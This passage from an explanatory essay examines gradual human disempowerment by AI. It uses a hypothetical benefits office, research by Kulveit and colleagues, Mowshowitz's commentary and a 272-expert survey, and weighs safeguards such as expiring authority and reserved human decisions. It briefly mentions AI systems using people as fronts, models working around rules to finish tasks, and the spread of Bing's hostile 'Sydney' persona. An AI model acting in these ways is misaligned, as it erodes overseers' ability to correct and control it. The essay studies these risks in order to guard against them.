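5. A loss of influence in one system can cause losses in the others.
6. Enough of these losses would leave people unable to influence what happens or to command resources, perhaps even the resources they need to survive.

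The best-supported claim is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on those people. Pay for work has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so firms need people both as workers and as customers. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, and some historians trace schooling and political rights partly to this need. Kulveit and colleagues also point to *rentier states*, which rely largely on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. This pattern is suggestive, but Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, so good institutions can evidently outlast some of the need that helped create them.

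The less a state depends on taxes from workers, the less revenue it loses when they strike. If taxes on pay supply 60% of its revenue, a strike by a tenth of all workers, on average pay, costs it about 6% of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If nearly all its revenue comes from AI companies' profits and only 5% from taxes on pay, the same strike costs it about 0.5%. The workers can still vote, but they have lost most of their other ways to put pressure on the government.

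Kulveit and colleagues forecast that AI will remove the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into other work, but they expect AI to compete with people at nearly all work. We can only guess what institutions would then do, because nobody has seen a modern economy or state that runs without people. For instance, it seems likely that a government with automated police would find repression easier, because human officials and soldiers can refuse orders.

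The argument about culture is the most speculative. In the past, a belief or custom that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, this limit weakens. The paper's example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, and a single chatbot is weak evidence for a claim about culture as a whole.

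Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't count on a healthy state to correct a harmful economy, because influence between systems can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their wealth to shape laws and public attitudes. State intervention can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they now depend on the state, which needs them less than before. History supports the claim that influence spreads between systems, but it doesn't show that the overall effect must be bad, since many governments eventually restricted tobacco and smoking fell.

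The paper describes a mild and an extreme outcome but gives no probability for either. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with all six of the paper's claims and calls gradual disempowerment the default outcome, even if developers learn to make AI systems do what their users want.

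Mowshowitz also distinguishes the point when people can no longer change course from the point when they suffer the consequences. He quotes a forecast by the researcher known as Davidad, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years but human extinction, if it came, only after 10 to 20 years. Mowshowitz thought it possible that the point of no return had already passed in early 2025. That claim is hard to assess because nobody has proposed an observation that would confirm it or rule it out. A single institution's situation is much easier to examine.

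### What makes withdrawal difficult

Officers who stop deciding appeals may lose the skill, and the benefits office can also end up without recent records of how officers reason. In the adviser's first months, officers wrote down why they granted or refused each claim. The files from later years hold only the adviser's summaries and the officers' signatures. A new officer studying those later files to learn how a person weighs a hardship claim would find only the adviser's examples.

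Other organisations also adapt to the adviser's speed. Suppose the payments agency once waited four weeks for a ruling, but its software now closes any claim that has no ruling after two days. Officers who need 80 minutes for a file could still decide correctly but too late. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same problem in finance, where markets might move too fast for people to take part.

If the director wonders whether the office should drop its adviser, she will probably ask an AI system to compare the options. Even without any wish to protect itself or its vendor, that system will recommend keeping the adviser if it judges proposals by cost and waiting time, as the office has always asked it to. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. They also describe reviews of AI decisions that themselves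 rely on AI.

Sometimes the advice to continue will be right, but the handover will be no easier to reverse. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which company boards reject their AI systems' strategy and the share price collapses because that strategy was better. These boards could legally change direction, but they would lose money with every attempt and perhaps lose their jobs.

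The last obstacle is that a company with competitors may be unable to withdraw alone. Countries face a similar problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence.

For the benefits office, timing makes most of the difference:

| | Withdrawal in the first months | Withdrawal some years later |
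|---|---|---|
| Officers who can decide from the raw file | 20 | 2 |
| Reasons for past decisions | Written by officers | Written by the adviser |
| Time allowed for a ruling | Four weeks | Two days |
| Advice on whether to withdraw | From staff who know the work | From another AI system |
| Who has to agree | The director | The director, the ministry, the courts and the payments agency |
| Appeals waiting after a year | None | About 9,100 |

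The last row is based on each trained officer deciding 120 appeals a month. Two officers would decide 240 of the 1,000 that arrive, so the backlog would grow by 760 a month while the office spent a year training others. Twenty officers could then clear it in about six and a half months. This estimate is optimistic because the two officers would also have to do the training. A director could sensibly withdraw in stages, starting with hardship claims.

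Institutions have recovered lost skills before. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars, then brought it back in 2015 out of concern that hackers could disable satellite navigation. This was easier because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the skill, which its graduates needed to pass a licensing exam. If every benefits office in a country used the same AI adviser, there might be no office that had kept the old skills for others to learn from.

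### Would good advisers prevent this?

80,000 Hours lists several reasons to doubt that the problem is pressing, and the most hopeful is that advanced AI will help solve it. A trustworthy adviser could tell the director that her officers now catch only 5 of 50 planted errors, and draw up a training plan. It might do this better than any human consultant.

How much this helps depends on why authority is drifting. If the director hasn't noticed, a warning may be enough. If she has noticed but would lose too much by acting alone, she needs an agreement with the other offices. Mowshowitz stresses that the argument doesn't require AI systems to disobey, collude or even misunderstand their instructions, since each could serve its own user faithfully while the users compete. Still, AI could make agreements easier to reach. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests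 at the speed of the systems they deal with, though an office that relied on such a delegate would be depending on another AI adviser.

Another objection is that people will still own the AI systems and elect the governments. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen's response to the paper assumes that AI systems will have human owners who control them. Mowshowitz answers that owners will let their systems act alone because this works better, and that any who refuse will lose to owners who allow it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the owners would keep formal authority but lose real authority. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocrats, who had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs during it.

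But legal power matters more than this reply suggests. Poland abolished its system for sorting the unemployed, and OpenAI halted some of its own training in 2026. A parliament can ban an adviser without understanding it, but it needs another way to get the work done and enough independent information to know when a ban is justified. The objection therefore holds as long as people keep both, and ownership alone doesn't secure either.

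Better advice can also give people more control over their own lives. A claimant who could never afford a lawyer can ask a chat assistant which grounds of appeal she has, and win a case she would otherwise have dropped. Any account of lost human influence that omits this gain is one-sided. But people can gain control over their own affairs while the public loses control over its institutions. The claimant may be much better at using the benefit rules than her parents were, while she and everyone else have less say in what the rules are. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, where many Indigenous artists now have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal within the states around them.

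### Would a permanent handover be so bad?

Some people would accept a permanent handover. 80,000 Hours allows that a society run by benevolent AI systems might look like a utopia, and that humanity might one day willingly leave the future to AI systems it considers worthy descendants. It worries about an accidental handover that few people would endorse.

Whether a permanent handover is acceptable depends on how sure people can be that the advisers are good. Suppose a future under good advisers is worth 100, a future run by people is worth 60, and a future under bad advisers is worth 0. Suppose also that keeping the ability to take back control lowers the value of either outcome by 5, and that people who keep it would notice bad advisers in time and return to the human-run future. If the chance that the advisers are good is 90%, a permanent handover is worth 90 on average, and a reversible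 one is worth 91 (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 55). The permanent handover is worth more on average once that chance exceeds about 92%.

Someone confident enough in the advisers could therefore reasonably think reversibility a waste. But the threshold depends heavily on how bad the bad outcome is. If that outcome is worth −1,000 because people might not survive it, the threshold rises to 99.5%. It is hard to imagine a test that would justify so much confidence in advisers that nobody could ever correct again. Accuracy today wouldn't be enough, because vendors replace their models and the next century's advisers would be different systems. People born after the handover would also have had no say in it.

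### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. The experts rated the severity of risks in the areas they knew, over the five years to 2030. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

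One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers both people delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. The experts did not rate it among the five most severe risks. But they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Only five risks stayed above 10% in that scenario, and loss of agency was not one of them, so the panel's average estimate for it was between 5% and 10%.

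The experts were more worried about people gaining power through AI. They put the chance of catastrophe from concentration of power at 18% if nothing changes and 11% with precautions. For competition between developers or states, the figures were about 17% and 7%.

Some experts discussed reversal in their written comments. One thought that people would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they could no longer just turn them off and diagnose a problem. Another wrote that overreliance grows unnoticed and is "extremely difficult to reverse once institutionalized". A third, who put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10% without new precautions and 5% with them, explained that cheap precautions seldom address gradual disempowerment. These are individual opinions, and the panel as a whole was not asked how reversible each risk is.

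The definition of "catastrophe" included more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion. As one expert complained, a million software engineers on $100,000 a year losing a year's work would meet that standard, even if society did very well overall. Such a catastrophe need not be permanent, and a slow handover could become permanent after 2030 without causing one. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The percentages are best read as a rough measure of concern.

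The experts considered users and the public most exposed to nearly all the risks, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with those risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary, concludes that voluntary action by developers won't be enough, because a company that slows down for safety bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit.

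### Safeguards and what they cost

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about institutions. They propose, among other things, legal limits on what AI systems may decide and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect most such limits to be stopgaps, because each one sacrifices something valuable, and the temptation to get round it grows with the sacrifice. A safeguard therefore has to be judged by what it sacrifices as well as what it protects. Hardly any trials have been run in offices that use AI advisers, so the evidence for most of the safeguards below comes from other fields or from arithmetic.

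**Authority can be granted for a fixed term.** If the adviser's power to settle appeals ends after three years, somebody has to decide to renew it, so it can't become permanent just because nobody acted. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until it let them lapse in 2020. An expiry date evidently forces a debate more reliably than it ends a power. A vendor that might lose the contract in three years will also charge more or invest less, a disadvantage that a rival organization with a permanent arrangement avoids.

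Individual practice keeps up officers' skills, but regularly switching the adviser off for the whole office also tests everything their work depends on. The office would learn in a planned week, rather than in an emergency, that the payments agency closes claims after two days. Of the roughly 230 appeals that arrive in a week, officers who are right 80% of the time would get 46 wrong, compared with about 12 for an adviser that is right 95% of the time. The office could keep the adviser running without showing officers its advice, then compare the results before sending any letters. This would catch many of the extra errors but cause some delay.

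The larger expense is staff. If nine officers who can take back the work cost £40,000 a year each, that adds £30 to each of the year's 12,000 appeals. A ministry can choose to pay that, but an insurer with the same number of claims would have to add £30 to the cost of handling each one while its competitors did not.

**Several independent advisers.** An office that uses two vendors can easily drop one, and its officers can look for errors in the appeals on which the two advisers disagree. If each adviser is wrong on 50 appeals in 1,000 and their errors are independent, they disagree on 95 appeals and are both wrong on only two or three. But if half of each adviser's errors are shared, they disagree on just 50 and are both wrong on 25, which officers have no reason to check because the advisers agree.

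Two AI advisers are likely to share errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two language models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second adviser makes the office less dependent on a single vendor, but the office has to pay for another licence. It also does little to return decisions to people, because officers who sign whatever two advisers agree on have no more authority than before.

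**Publishing overruling rates** would let claimants and parliament see authority shifting while there was still time to react. It would cost little, and Kulveit and colleagues want similar figures for whole economies, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do if they found a problem, which is a fair question about any measurement.

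A published rate can also do harm if it becomes a target. Suppose the ministry demands that officers overrule 5% of 1,000 recommendations, and they meet the target by picking 50 appeals at random. If the adviser made 10 errors in the 1,000, the officers will correct about half an error on average and add about 50 new ones. The ministry would do better to publish the share of planted errors that officers catch, and to write the grant so that it lapses if that share falls below, say, half. A private firm may still resist publishing this share, because a bad figure drives customers to competitors that publish nothing.

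**Decisions reserved to people.** The law can require that people, not AI advisers, make some decisions. The familiar weakness is that a person may sign without thinking, and Mowshowitz expects much worse under competition. He asks what use human oversight is if the people know they can't decide well and that arguing with the AI will slow things down and probably get them replaced. AI systems might also find people willing to act as fronts for them.

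This is a strong objection to reserving large numbers of routine decisions, where each hour of delay costs money. It is weaker for the few decisions that determine whether the arrangement can be undone, such as whether to renew the adviser, accept a new version, extend it to new kinds of appeal or cut the number of trained officers. These might come up a few times a year. Reserving them for a named group of people, who must hear from someone other than the adviser and its vendor, would delay them by perhaps a few weeks. In finance or defence, a rival might gain from those weeks, so even this delay could be too much for one organisation or country to accept alone.

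### Developers' rules on human control

AI companies also write rules for how their models should treat human decisions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes human agency one of five values for its models. The others are faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. Microsoft went further in a draft code for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

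Rules like these address an AI system that resists withdrawal, which is the danger in the usual takeover story. They help the benefits office much less, because its adviser would not resist being switched off at any time. The office has too few trained officers, two for 1,000 appeals a month, and rules about the model's behaviour can't change that.

A value such as human agency could do more in private use, if it led assistants to help people think decisions through. But it can conflict with doing what the user wants, as with the people who had Claude write their romantic messages. If a company's assistant kept handing such decisions back to users, some might switch to an assistant that didn't. Microsoft's rule has a drawback too, because a model that gives up when the rules block it will finish fewer tasks than one that finds a way around them.

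Competition would matter much less if every firm had to bear the same cost. A law could require all insurers to keep enough trained staff to work for a month without their AI advisers, much as banks must hold capital against unexpected losses. The £30 a claim would then raise every insurer's prices and give none of them an advantage. Insurers abroad could still undercut them unless the law also applied to any company that sells to the country's residents.
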